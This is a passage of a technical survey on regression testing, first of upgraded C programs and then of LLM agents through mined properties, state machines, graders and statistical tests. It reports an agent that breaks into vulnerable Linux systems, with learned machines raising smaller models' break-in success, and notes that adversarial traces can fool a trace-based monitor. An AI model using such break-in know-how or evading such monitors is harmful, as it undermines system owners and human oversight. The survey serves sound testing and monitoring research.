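The single false alarm, which recurred in all three ABB cases, also came from a gap in the tests. The upgrade had changed behaviour that the tests didn't cover well, so the filter for intended changes lacked the test evidence it needed. The 2014 results contradict Pastore and Mariani's later statement that VART had never reported a false alarm.

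Five out of six is encouraging, but the cases were mixed. The faults in Sort and the robotic arm were real regressions. The researchers created the three ABB faults by altering constants and inserted the Grep fault from the repository. The robotic arm had no test suite, so they generated 1,000 random inputs for it. The analysed programs had between 200 and about 4,700 lines of code. Pastore and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

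### Checking upgrades without a model checker

VART needs the source code of both versions, which a customer who buys a software component often doesn't have. McCamant and Ernst (2004) had already developed a method for this situation in *Early Identification of Incompatibilities in Multi-component Upgrades*. The customer mines properties from an application's calls to the old component. The vendor mines properties from the new component's tests and sends them to the customer. An automatic theorem prover then compares the two sets.

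For a single function $f$, let $U(f)$ be the properties of the arguments that the application passes, and $U(f'|f)$ the properties of the results it has received for them. Let $C(f)$ and $C(f'|f)$ be the corresponding properties from the vendor's tests. The upgrade passes if

$$U(f) \Rightarrow C(f) \quad\text{and}\quad \big(U(f) \wedge C(f'|f)\big) \Rightarrow U(f'|f)$$

The condition on the left requires the application's calls to be of a kind the vendor has tested. The one on the right requires the new component's results for those calls to have every property the application has seen so far. For example, suppose a component stores a number and returns it plus one. The application has only stored even numbers, so it has only received odd ones. The vendor tested all sorts of numbers, so its mined properties don't include one that says results are odd. The prover can still approve the upgrade,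 because an even number plus one is odd. A tool that only checked whether each old property was in the new list would have raised a false alarm.

McCamant and Ernst tried this on two versions of the Linux C library, a collection of functions that nearly every Linux program uses. They recorded 48 programs during 20 minutes of ordinary use and analysed the 76 library functions that at least four of them called. The library had only a limited test suite, so for each program they used the calls made by all the other programs as the tests. The tool correctly reported changed behaviour in 10 functions and correctly approved 57. For the other 9, it warned of a difference that the researchers believe wasn't there.

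Harmless true warnings outnumbered false ones. A user of one program would have had to look at 2.69 functions on average. Of these, 0.75 were flagged falsely, and 1.94 had changed in ways that made no difference to the program. All 48 programs worked properly with both versions, so none of the warnings pointed to a failure.

The tool also detected two changes that did cause trouble, though McCamant and Ernst chose these cases because they already knew of the incompatibilities. In one, the library began rounding file times to the nearest second instead of dropping the fraction. This gave some files times in the future, which made a widely used build tool stop with an error. The library's developers reversed the change after complaints.

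McCamant and Ernst also "upgrade" the old component to itself to separate real differences from weaknesses of the method. Nothing has changed, so any warning must be a false alarm and will probably appear in the real comparison too. Users can then concentrate on the warnings that appear only with the new version. McCamant and Ernst handle failures that depend on chance, such as a full disk or a broken cable, by assuming that if they never happened with the old component, they won't happen with the new one. They admit that this is unsound but say it works in practice.

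Other researchers used mined properties to explain failures. *Dynamic detection of COTS component incompatibility* (Mariani and Pezzè, 2007) presents Behavior Capture and Test (BCT), a technique developed for commercial components that compares a component's behaviour in a new setting with models mined from earlier use. *Dynamic Analysis for Diagnosing Integration Faults* (Mariani, Pastore and Pezzè, 2011) reports that BCT gave useful information about the causes of failures in 69% of its case studies.

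Radar, on which VART is built, does something similar for upgrades, starting from a test that the base version passes and the updated version fails. It lists the properties that the failing run violates, in order of time. *Dynamic Analysis of Upgrades in C/C++ Software* (Pastore, Mariani and colleagues, 2012) describes a salary program with nearly the same fault as the shop example. A function starts returning −1 instead of 0 for people who have left the company, but the code that computes the average salary still skips only zeros. A test that expects an average of 30,000 gets 19,999, and Radar's list leads from the unexpected −1 to the faulty loop.

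Radar worked on 8 of 10 upgrades, and between 40% and 100% of the violations it reported in each were effects of the fault. Its task is easier than VART's because a failing test has already shown that something is wrong, while VART has to determine whether there is a fault when every test passes.

A much simpler way to reduce the number of reports is to leave out violations that already occurred in the base version. Legunsen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried this on 200 versions of 10 Java projects in *Techniques for Evolution-Aware Runtime Verification*. They monitored the projects' tests against 161 hand-written rules about Java's standard library. One rule requires a program to check that a text has another word before asking for it. The monitor reported an average of 54 violations per version. The researchers then matched code locations between each version and the one before, and hid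 any violation where the same rule had already been broken at the same place. This left 33 new violations in total, in 16 of the 200 versions.

A new violation isn't necessarily a bug, and Legunsen and colleagues used the 33 new violations to check whether their faster monitoring methods missed any, not to count bugs. Even in ordinary software, five of the 33 (15%) were due to chance. They came from flaky tests, whose behaviour varies from run to run, and could just as well have appeared in the older version.

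The same idea could partly replace VART's proof on the base version. If a tester runs both versions on the same new inputs and both violate a mined property, the property was overfitted and the upgrade didn't cause the violation. This check needs no source code, but it removes a false property only if one of the new inputs violates it. It also can't distinguish intended changes from faults, since both appear only in the updated version.

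### What VART relies on

VART depends on several features of ordinary C upgrades, most of which are missing when a developer retrains a neural network. One is that some program points exist in both versions. VART compares the two source files line by line and mines properties only at statements the upgrade left unchanged, so it can check each property at the same place in the updated version.

The variables at those points must also keep their names. VART inserts the properties into the updated program, compiles it, and drops any property that causes an error. If a programmer renames `total` to `sum`, VART drops the property `total` ≥ 0 without a warning, even though the quantity is still there.

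The change has to be local. VART mines properties only in the changed functions, the functions that call them and the functions they call. This reduces the amount of analysis, but VART will miss a fault whose effects appear only further away. Changes that affect many functions are also a problem. Radar, which selects program points in much the same way, failed on two of its ten upgrades because recording values at the roughly 700 points they required made the programs too slow to analyse. Its practical limit was around 500 points.

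VART also requires code that a model checker can translate into a formula. Without such code, the mined properties remain likely invariants, and a tester has no general way to separate the true ones from the overfitted ones. The filters removed about a third of the mined properties for the second study's robotic arm but more than 99% for Sort, so a tester can't predict the amount of overfitting from the number of properties.

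Finally, the tests have to reflect what the developers want. The filter treats everything that happens during a passing test as intended, including behaviour the test doesn't check. Suppose a developer in the shop example had added a test that calls `availableProducts` with a product outside the catalogue, only to check that the program doesn't crash. The test would pass while `avail` and `total` were both −1. VART would treat both values as intended and drop the two properties that expose the fault.

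## What can be mined from a model seen only through its inputs and outputs?

Two versions of a retrained language model have no shared source lines where a tester could compare them and no named variables to record. The regular places and values in their traces come from the software around the model.

### What a tester can record

An agent's trace has natural boundaries where the user's message arrives, the model calls a tool, the tool returns a result, and the model replies. These boundaries can serve as program points. A call to a tool named `refund` corresponds to a function entry in Daikon, and the tool's result to the function's exit. The variables are the tool's name and arguments, the contents of its result, the format and length of a reply, and any labels a grader gives the text.

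VART loses a property whenever a programmer renames a variable. Properties of tool calls are less fragile, because the company that runs an agent writes the tool definitions and can keep them unchanged when it switches to a newer model.

Testers differ in how much they can see. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) records tool calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools, and needs neither the prompts nor the model's reasoning. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentEval, a tool that can only start a conversation, send messages and read replies. A language model labels each reply with an activity, such as "request confirmation", and AgentEval links activities that follow each other into a graph. For a simulated airline agent, the graph had 46 activities and 54 transitions. In the conversations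 used to build it, the agent reported a cancellation only after the customer had confirmed it. AgentEval then writes tests that try to get past such checks, and a tester can rerun them after an update. The false-alarm rates were 3 to 7% on four agents. No chat-only method could detect a cancellation that the agent never mentioned.

Some tools mine rules without traces. *AgenTest* (2026) and *Willful Disobedience* (2026) extract them from an agent's prompts and tool descriptions, which describe what the agent should do rather than what it did.

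### Exact values, order and graders' labels

Properties of a black-box model fall into three kinds, according to how a tester observes them.

| Kind | Example | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | a refund never exceeds the order's value | two numbers from the trace |
| Order | an identity check comes before every refund | the names and order of the tool calls |
| Graded | the assistant declines to give a dosage | a grader's label for each reply |

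*MENTOR* (2026), a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a manual, similarly divides its specifications into argument constraints, temporal requirements and labels drawn from free text.

An ordinary program can check exact properties without any need for judgement. It can detect some of the changes that Chishti and colleagues saw between Claude models: a model added explanations when the prompt asked for code only, wrapped its output in extra metadata, or raised a different type of error. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) recommends fixed inputs and simple scoring rules, such as exact matching, so that one person can repeat a study on every release. It also warns that a single word in a prompt can shift the results, so even an accurate score may apply to only one phrasing of the question.

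A model can behave differently each time it runs the same task, even if every run is recorded exactly. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, using simulated tools that always gave the same result for the same input. On a scale where 1 means identical, two runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.87 in the order of their tool calls and 0.69 in the arguments. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. A test that required the old reply word for word would fail almost every time, even if the model hadn't been updated.

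Most of the variation in arguments was harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in the next. A property like "the refund never exceeds the order's value" can hold despite such variation, but one that fixes the exact text of an argument probably can't. A change in the order of tool calls is a better warning of failure than a change in wording. When the order of a model's tool calls was at least 0.90 similar across runs, the model completed 90.2% of runs correctly, compared with 61.2% when similarity was lower.

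Graded properties vary from run to run too, and the grader adds its own mistakes. Searching for phrases like "I can't help with that" doesn't remove the need for a grader, because fixed rules can't handle soft refusals or partial help, as *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) points out. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a language model judged whether a chatbot had refused and agreed with the final human label on 95 of 100 responses. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), GPT-4o matched human labels on only 103 of 132 responses. The researchers had deliberately included many responses on which automatic graders disagreed, so this understates GPT-4o's usual accuracy. On the other hand, the 132 exclude 108 responses that the human raters found ambiguous or only partly compliant.

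Graders can also be biased in one direction. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests graders on human rights violations, found that the model Fanar missed violations 14 to 20 times as often as it wrongly reported them, unless its prompt included examples. Another grader wrongly reported violations more often than it missed them.

These errors affect the mining itself. Suppose a model always declines to give a dosage, and the grader mislabels 1 refusal in 100. The chance that 500 traces contain no apparent violation is

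$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$$

Daikon drops a property at the first counterexample, so the grader's errors would almost certainly make it drop this true property. A property checked by a grader has to be stated as a rate, such as "the grader labels at least 98% of these replies as refusals". When a tester compares the rates of two versions, the grader's errors cancel out only if they are equally frequent on both. For example, an update that replaced flat refusals with partial answers would produce more of the replies that are hardest to grade.

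### Building a state machine from agent traces

Tool calls give a reliable record of order, and Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, turn such records into finite-state machines. The method is simple enough to follow on a small example. Suppose a shop's refund agent always checks the customer's identity and looks up the order before it pays, but not always in the same order. The traces contain 100 conversations of each kind:

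- verify, lookup, refund
- lookup, verify, refund

The method starts with activity extraction, where fixed rules turn each message into one symbol. If the message calls a tool, the symbol is the tool's name. Otherwise it is an action tag, a command or, if there is neither, the sender and type of message, such as "user: text". This step discards arguments and wording, so the machine can express only properties about the order of symbols. The rules produced between 6 and 42 different symbols in each of 12 public datasets of agent traces.

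Next, the method arranges the sequences in a prefix tree, where traces share a path until they differ. The refund tree has two branches because its traces differ from the first step. A prefix tree accepts a sequence only if it matches all or the start of a trace used to build the tree. That is far too strict, given that one dataset of 2,000 coding runs contained 1,730 different sequences.

The method therefore merges all points in the tree that follow the same activity. The point after "lookup" and the point after "verify, lookup" become one state, because lookup was the last activity in both. The merged machine has one state for each activity plus a start state, and its transitions record which activity directly followed which. Finally, the method drops transitions that occurred only once, unless a state has no other way out. The refund machine keeps all six of its transitions:

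| From | To | Count |
|---|---|---|
| start | verify | 100 |
| start | lookup | 100 |
| verify | lookup | 100 |
| verify | refund | 100 |
| lookup | verify | 100 |
| lookup | refund | 100 |

This machine accepts "lookup, refund", a refund with no identity check, because half the conversations began with a lookup and in the other half the refund came directly after a lookup. No conversation actually followed that sequence. The rule "verify comes before every refund" also held in all 200 traces, and it rejects "lookup, refund". Two testers could therefore mine different properties from the same traces, and only one of those properties would catch the missing check.

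Cho and colleagues measure how well a machine fits a trace by its fitness. If the trace has $T$ steps and the machine has a transition for $k$ of them, then

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{k}{T}$$

and the fitness for a set of traces is the average. "Lookup, refund" has a fitness of 1. On traces that the researchers had set aside before building the machines, fitness was at least 0.997 for all 12 datasets, with only 7 to 43 states per machine.

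On the datasets used to test whether the machines accept too much, they rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled ones. On three sets of customer service traces, they rejected at least 93% of sequences with two neighbouring steps swapped, but only 61 to 80% of those with one step missing. This is a serious weakness for safety testing, where the missing step could be an identity check.

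### One machine for four language models

The customer service traces come from tau2-bench, a benchmark with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. They cover GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cho and colleagues built one machine from all four models' traces and found that its fitness was 1.000 on each model separately. They take this as evidence that an agent's tools, tasks and prompts shape the order of its actions more than the language model does.

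The result follows almost entirely from pooling the traces. Merging states never removes a transition, so a machine accepts the traces used to build it, except where the last step drops rare transitions. Suppose one model always verified before refunding and another always refunded before verifying. A machine built from both would accept both models' traces with a fitness of 1.000, even though the models performed the steps in opposite orders. Testing on fresh traces makes little difference, because each model's own machine already had a fitness of 0.999 to 1.000 on that model's fresh traces, and the pooled machine contains practically all the transitions of the four separate machines.

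A better test is to build a machine from one model's traces and replay another model's traces on it. The average fitness was 0.962 for airline, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom. The four models also shared 80 to 92% of their main transitions, so they behave alike. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) found similar agreement among coding agents, with a few exceptions, such as what Qwen3-Max tended to do after a search.

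Still, a fitness of 0.962 leaves room to detect a change of model. The airline test traces average about 25 steps, so 0.962 means roughly one unfamiliar step per conversation. A tester who built the machine from the base version's traces alone and listed the new transitions would have a good chance of noticing a switch between two of these models, but would miss it if the machine were built from both versions' traces. Successive versions of one model may be more alike than these four, which come from two companies, but a tester can't assume so. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, ran 5,760 compliance tests on agents built on three open-weight models. Some switches between models changed the agents' behaviour significantly and others didn't, although the rules, memory and persona stayed the same.

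A new transition is evidence of a change only if the base version's traces would probably have contained it. Cho and colleagues derive how many traces this takes. If a machine has $r$ transitions, each appearing in a trace with probability at least $p$, then the chance of missing any of them is at most $\delta$ after

$$N \ge \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

independent traces. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives 693 traces. If the rarest transition appears in only 1 trace in 1,000, the number rises to about 6,900.

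Even when structure reveals a change, it doesn't show whether the change was harmful. On tau2-bench, the machines built from successful runs and from failed runs were identical. The two groups differed only in how often they used each transition.

### What transition frequencies add

The counts on the transitions give an estimate of how likely each step is. Cho and colleagues use them to calculate the average surprise of a trace,

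$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 P(a_t \mid q_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the activity at step $t$ and $q_t$ the state before it. They then tried to predict which runs had failed. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Fitness alone scored about 0.5. A classifier that used surprise and several measurements for each state scored between 0.70 and 0.94 on nine datasets, including 0.89 on one that labels runs as safe or unsafe.

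Frequencies account for only part of the classifier's performance, because it also used message lengths and error rates. On one set of coding runs, a score based only on transition probabilities reached 0.63, while the fuller set of measurements reached 0.81. On another set, the gap was negligible. The classifier also needs past runs with known outcomes. Some warning signs carry over to a different model. When the researchers trained the classifier on one model's runs and applied it to another's, its average AUROC on tau2-bench was 0.79, down from 0.88.

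Comparing frequencies between versions can reveal changes that the list of transitions can't. Suppose the updated refund agent skips the identity check whenever it begins with a lookup. No new transition appears, but the share of lookups that lead straight to a refund rises from 50% to 100%. If the agent skips the check in only 1 conversation in 100, the share rises to just 51%, which is easy to overlook. In both cases, the ordering rule identifies each conversation that skipped the check.

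The surprise of a single trace does not distinguish the unsafe trace, "lookup, refund", from the two normal conversations. Every step in all three has a probability of one half, so their average surprise is the same. Because the unsafe trace is one step shorter, the machine gives it a probability of 1/4, twice that of either normal conversation.

Half of all refunds can even lose their identity check without changing the machine. Suppose the updated version produces 100 conversations of "lookup, refund" and 100 of "verify, lookup, verify, refund". The pair counts are then exactly those in the table above, 100 for each of the six transitions. An update is unlikely to produce this exact pattern by accident, but the example shows how much information is lost when a machine's state is only the last activity. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could construct traces that pass in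 this way.

### ATLAS and machines with a longer memory

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) learns machines with more memory. It studies an AI agent that tries to break into computers by typing shell commands. The commands vary too much for simple extraction rules, so a language model abstracts them in three stages. It reads all the runs and proposes categories for the commands and their outputs, merges categories that mean the same thing, and then labels every step using the final list. For example, it might label an output as revealing administrator rights that the agent can exploit.

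This makes it possible to mine free-form behaviour, but the order properties depend on a language model's labels, which can be wrong in the same ways as a grader's. To compare two versions, a tester would have to label the second version's behaviour with the categories from the first. Otherwise, a new name for the same action could be mistaken for new behaviour.

ATLAS then applies Alergia, an established algorithm that also begins with a prefix tree but merges two states only if what follows them is statistically similar. In the refund example, "verify" always follows an initial lookup, while "refund" always follows "verify, lookup". With 100 traces of each kind, Alergia would keep the two states separate, and the resulting machine would reject "lookup, refund". But if only a few conversations ended in a refund, the states could look similar enough to merge.

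The longer memory divides the same traces among more states, which leaves fewer observations for each. Cho and colleagues found in their tests that Alergia's machines had up to six times as many states as their own, with about the same fitness. Measurements taken from Alergia's machines were also worse at predicting failure on 8 of 9 datasets.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recorded 20 runs on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable Linux systems. On one system, any user could run commands as administrator. The learned machine shows that the agent took control immediately after discovering this in 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring first. They also used the machines to give smaller language models step-by-step hints. One model's successes rose from 1 to 23 in 60 attempts, and another's from 3 to 17, so the machines contained useful information about how to break in.

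Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest comparing machines across releases but didn't try it, so they haven't shown that the machines can detect a regression. One of their machines had 57 states but was built from 20 runs, so many of its probabilities must rest on a handful of observations. A difference between two such machines could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing what to look for

"Verify comes before every refund" is simple to mine and check, but it too can miss faults. An agent that verifies one customer and then refunds another satisfies it. To rule this out, the property must require the same customer in both calls, much as Ammons and colleagues linked socket calls by the values they share. *AgentLTL* (2026) has a language for such rules, and a program can check them without a grader. An agent that issues a refund after a failed identity check also satisfies the simple rule. The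 language in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) allows rules that refer to a tool's output, so a rule could require the check to have succeeded. A miner could use statements in these languages as templates, but each extra argument or result that a template can mention adds candidates to test and makes it more likely that some will hold only by coincidence.

TraceAegis, by Liu and colleagues, mines both the order of an agent's tool calls and the values in its traces. It arranges the tools in levels according to when the agent calls them, then cuts each trace into short units that follow those levels. A language model summarises the values that occurred in each kind of unit. In traces from a simulated clinic, for instance, knee pain and arm pain both led to a referral to orthopaedics, so the summary lists both symptoms as conditions for that referral.

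The researchers tested TraceAegis on 300 abnormal clinic traces, half with a new sequence of calls and half with a familiar sequence that had something wrong in it. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 141 of the 150 new sequences and 148 of the 150 familiar ones, and about 3% of its alarms were false. Without the conditions on values, it caught 92% of the abnormal traces instead of 96%, and 10% of its alarms were false. Without the levels, 35% of its alarms were false. TraceAegis may do worse in regression testing, because the researchers created these anomalies with unusual requests and altered tool responses rather than by retraining a model.

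Mined value conditions can also overfit, as Daikon's array lengths did. If no patient in the traces had wrist pain, the updated version would violate the rule the first time it correctly referred such a patient to orthopaedics.

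## How can a mined property be tested when outputs are random?

Daikon drops a candidate invariant at its first counterexample, which suits programs that always do the same thing on the same input. A language model may check the customer's identity in 999 refund conversations and skip the check in the next, with no update in between. The rule "the agent never pays a refund without an identity check" is then false of the base version too, so a single violation after an update is very weak evidence that the update changed the model's behaviour. A tester has to measure how often each version breaks the rule.

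### Violation rates and margins

Let $p_B$ be the probability that a run of the base version breaks a property, and $p_U$ the same probability for the updated version on the same kind of input. The update has caused a regression if

$$p_U - p_B > \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a margin, the largest increase the tester is willing to ignore. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for regression-testing agents, defines a regression in the same way, as a fall in the pass rate beyond a margin. The right margin depends on the property. One extra formatting error in 100 replies may not matter, but one extra unverified refund in 100 probably does.

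A tester can only estimate these rates. If $n$ independent runs contain no violation, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 clean traces, the bound is about 0.3%. A shop that pays 100,000 refunds a month could therefore pay about 300 unverified refunds a month even if its rule held in all 1,000 traces.

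Now suppose the updated version breaks the rule three times in 1,000 runs. If the two versions were equally likely to break it, all three violations would fall among the updated version's runs with probability

$$\frac{1000}{2000}\times\frac{999}{1999}\times\frac{998}{1998}\approx 0.12$$

This is the one-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test, the probability of a result at least this bad for the new version if nothing has changed. The tester would need five violations in the new version against none in the old to get below the customary limit of 0.05. A 95% confidence interval for the increase in the violation rate runs from about −0.1 to 0.9 percentage points, which rules out an increase of one point but not of half a point. With a margin of half a point, the verdict must therefore be "inconclusive", which Bhardwaj's framework includes as a third outcome beside pass and fail.

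The number of runs that each version needs is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_B(1-p_B)+p_U(1-p_U)\big]}{(p_U-p_B)^2}$$

where $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ are constants from the normal distribution. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detection, the squared sum is about 8.6.

| Violation rate before and after | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 215 |
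| 0.1% and 1.1% | 1,020 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 25,600 |

These numbers are enough to detect that the rate has risen at all. Showing that the rise exceeds a margin takes more.

The calculations also assume independent runs. Ten runs on each of 100 prompts usually contain less information than one run on each of 1,000 prompts. Similarly, Daikon's 1,107 samples of an array element came from only 100 arrays. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent led to a false finding of a difference in 18.8% of simulations. Treating each repository as one unit reduced this to 3.5%.

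### Testing a thousand properties at once

A miner can easily produce 1,000 properties. If none of them has changed and the tester checks each at a significance level of 0.05, the tester should expect up to 50 false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.00005, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%.

This protection makes rare regressions hard to detect. With 1,000 runs of each version and no violations in the base version, the updated version has to break a property about 15 times before the tester can report it. If an update made the agent skip the identity check in 1% of refunds, the tester would expect 10 violations and would catch the regression only about 8% of the time. If the tester chose 20 important properties before the comparison, 9 violations would be enough.

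The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reports that are false. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

It then reports the first $k$ properties. With $q$ = 0.05, about 5% of the reports may be false on average. If 40 of the 1,000 properties each show nine violations against none, the procedure reports all 40, because their p-value of 0.0019 is below 40/1000 × 0.05 = 0.002. Bonferroni would report none. The procedure helps most when an update breaks many properties, since a single regression still has to meet the Bonferroni limit. Its guarantee also depends on how the tests are related, and many mined properties overlap.

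### The selection effect

The miner causes a separate problem by choosing properties for their clean records. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate properties and the base version breaks each of them in 0.1% of runs. After 1,000 traces, the expected number with no violation is

$$1000\times 0.999^{1000}\approx 368$$

The tester then runs the same model another 1,000 times. On average, it breaks about 233 of the 368 surviving properties at least once:

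$$368\times\left(1-0.999^{1000}\right)\approx 233$$

A tester who thought these runs came from an updated version would have 233 apparent regressions to investigate, although nothing had changed. Daikon's test for coincidence wouldn't help, since a property with 1,000 samples and no violations passes it easily.

Requiring a statistically significant difference removes most of these reports, but it doesn't remove the bias. If the base version broke each of 1,000 properties in 0.5% of runs, about 7 would survive mining. In 1,000 fresh runs, about 4 of those 7 would fail five times or more, which looks significant compared with zero failures in mining. But properties are listed only if they had zero failures in mining, so that zero isn't a fair estimate of the base version's failure rate.

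A tester can get a fair estimate of how often the base version breaks each property from held-out traces, which are runs of that version that the miner never saw. In the first example, the tester should keep all 368 mined properties, count their violations in the held-out traces, and compare those counts with the updated version's. If nothing has changed, Fisher's test at 0.05 would then flag fewer than one of the 368 on average. Using the held-out traces to filter out every property that fails would be equivalent to mining 2,000 traces instead of 1,000. About 135 properties would survive both sets, and the unchanged model would still break about 85 of them in the next 1,000 runs.

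In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) look for differences between two models without mining invariants first. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses to related prompts and proposes a difference. A second language model then scores responses to held-out prompts by how well they fit the description of each model, without being shown which model wrote them. The researchers keep a proposal only if the scores separate the two models after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction that controls the false discovery rate at 0.05.

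Pope and colleagues compared a model with a copy that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 proposed differences survived testing. On prompts that asked the models to complete facts about people and other subjects, about 10 of 50 did, and the retrained model gave vaguer and less accurate answers. They also edited ten facts in a model, including one about Albania's capital, and the model began drifting into politics in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. A standard yes-or-no benchmark had shown almost no change. The method is therefore good at finding widespread side effects, but Pope and colleagues warn that it may miss rare failures.

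### Comparing the base version with itself

McCamant and Ernst's check of "upgrading" a component to itself also works for a language model. The tester mines properties from one set of base traces, measures their rates on another, and treats a third set as if it came from the updated version. Any reported regression is then a false alarm. If the self-comparison gives 12 reports and the real update gives 14, the tester has little evidence that the update caused regressions. This check also accounts for the effects of repeated prompts and inconsistent graders, which the formulas above leave out. Alternating runs of the two versions helps keep changes in the provider's servers from affecting only one version.

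*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times. After an update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, 254 test questions appeared to get worse, but 95% of the shuffles gave a count below 299. Shuffled data still contain the new version's answers, so real changes can inflate this limit. Comparing two sets of runs from the old version avoids the problem.

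### Stopping early

Agent runs cost money, so testers like to look at results as they come in and stop once the answer seems clear. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow this, because each look is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. Ameur and colleagues checked ordinary 95% intervals after every run, up to 3,000 runs, and the intervals contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of 200 simulations. Their alternative, a confidence sequence, is built to stay valid however often the tester looks. Its intervals contained the true value at every look in 99.5% of simulations, though they were wider on average at the end. The guarantee covers a single unchanging agent, so a tester needs a separate sequence for each version.

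A sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, saves more runs when the tester can name two rates to choose between. If the base version's violation rate is known to be 0.1% and the tester wants to detect a rise to 1.1%, the test tracks the probability of the results under the 1.1% rate divided by their probability under the 0.1% rate. Each violation multiplies this ratio by 11, and each clean run multiplies it by about 0.99. For about 5% false alarms and 10% misses, the tester reports a regression when the ratio reaches 18 and accepts the update when it falls to 0.105.

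Two violations within about 190 runs are enough to report a regression, and 224 clean runs in a row are enough to accept the update. Part of the reduction from the 1,020 runs in the table comes from treating the base rate as known. If held-out traces provide only a rough estimate of that rate, the test's error rates are also approximate.

### When the grader causes the change

A grader's mistakes can also look like a change in the model. Let sensitivity $s$ be the share of real violations that the grader detects, and specificity $t$ the share of acceptable runs that it correctly passes. If the true violation rate is $p$, the grader reports a rate of

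$$\hat p = s\,p + (1-t)(1-p)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends solving this for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{\hat p + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

Human labels on a sample of runs provide estimates of $s$ and $t$. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same information to adjust the limit instead. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, a 1% limit on true violations becomes a 1.89% limit on reported ones.

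Both methods can fail when an update changes the kind of text the grader reads. Suppose both versions break a rule in 0.1% of runs. With the grader just described, the base version's reported rate is 1.09%. The updated version's reported rate is 2.09% because it writes longer answers, which lower the grader's specificity to 98%. A correction that still assumes 99% specificity estimates the updated version's true rate at 1.2%, twelve times the actual rate.

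Ameur and colleagues show how large such errors can get. They cite an analysis in which three graders of web agents detected 84 to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs but only 18 to 48% in the longest third. In a partly simulated comparison, they applied the same correction to four agents, using the grader's true average error rates. The resulting estimates of success rates were off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts.

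They remedy this by having people label a random sample of each agent's runs and using the grader's mistakes there to correct the overall estimate. This kept the bias below 0.3 points. It works less well for rare violations. If an agent breaks a rule in 0.3% of runs, a random sample of 100 has only about a one in four chance of containing a violation.

A grader that reports nothing can't be corrected. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's food-ordering agent. The automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. By the rule of three, the flag rate was at most about 3%, but this did not bound the defect rate. In a later set of 220 conversations, the grader wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the gate ignored the grader's scores and failed a conversation only for crashes, missing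 replies or a few fixed checks. A tester can detect such a fault by running conversations with known violations through the whole system.

Graders also get updated. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which used language models to score essays, found that all five version changes it tested made the grader noticeably stricter or more lenient. A tester should therefore grade both versions' traces with the same grader, and regrade the old traces whenever the grader changes. Keeping the old grader isn't always possible, because a provider can restrict access to a model, as happened with one of the models during that study.

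### What studies of real updates found

Ma and colleagues showed in 2023 why single test cases make poor regression tests for language models. They asked five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family to label online comments and software discussions as toxic or non-toxic, using four different prompts. They treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update and found that 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. Of the cases where overall accuracy improved, 87.9% still lost at least one correct prediction.

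Random variation in the model's answers is unlikely to explain most of these regressions. Ma and colleagues ran each model 20 times on the same text, with random sampling turned on, to estimate how consistent its labels were. In 63.8% of the regressions, the model had given the same label all 20 times, though it could still give a different one up to 14% of the time.

The researchers concluded that a regression test should measure a slice, a group of similar cases, and fail only if the slice's score changes by more than a threshold. In the software discussions, 90% of regressions were on toxic texts, although only 42.5% of the texts were toxic. Overall accuracy would have hidden this. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for text classifiers, also compares rates of behaviour between versions and flags changes beyond a preset threshold. A mined property suits this approach because its violation rate is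 already a score over many runs.

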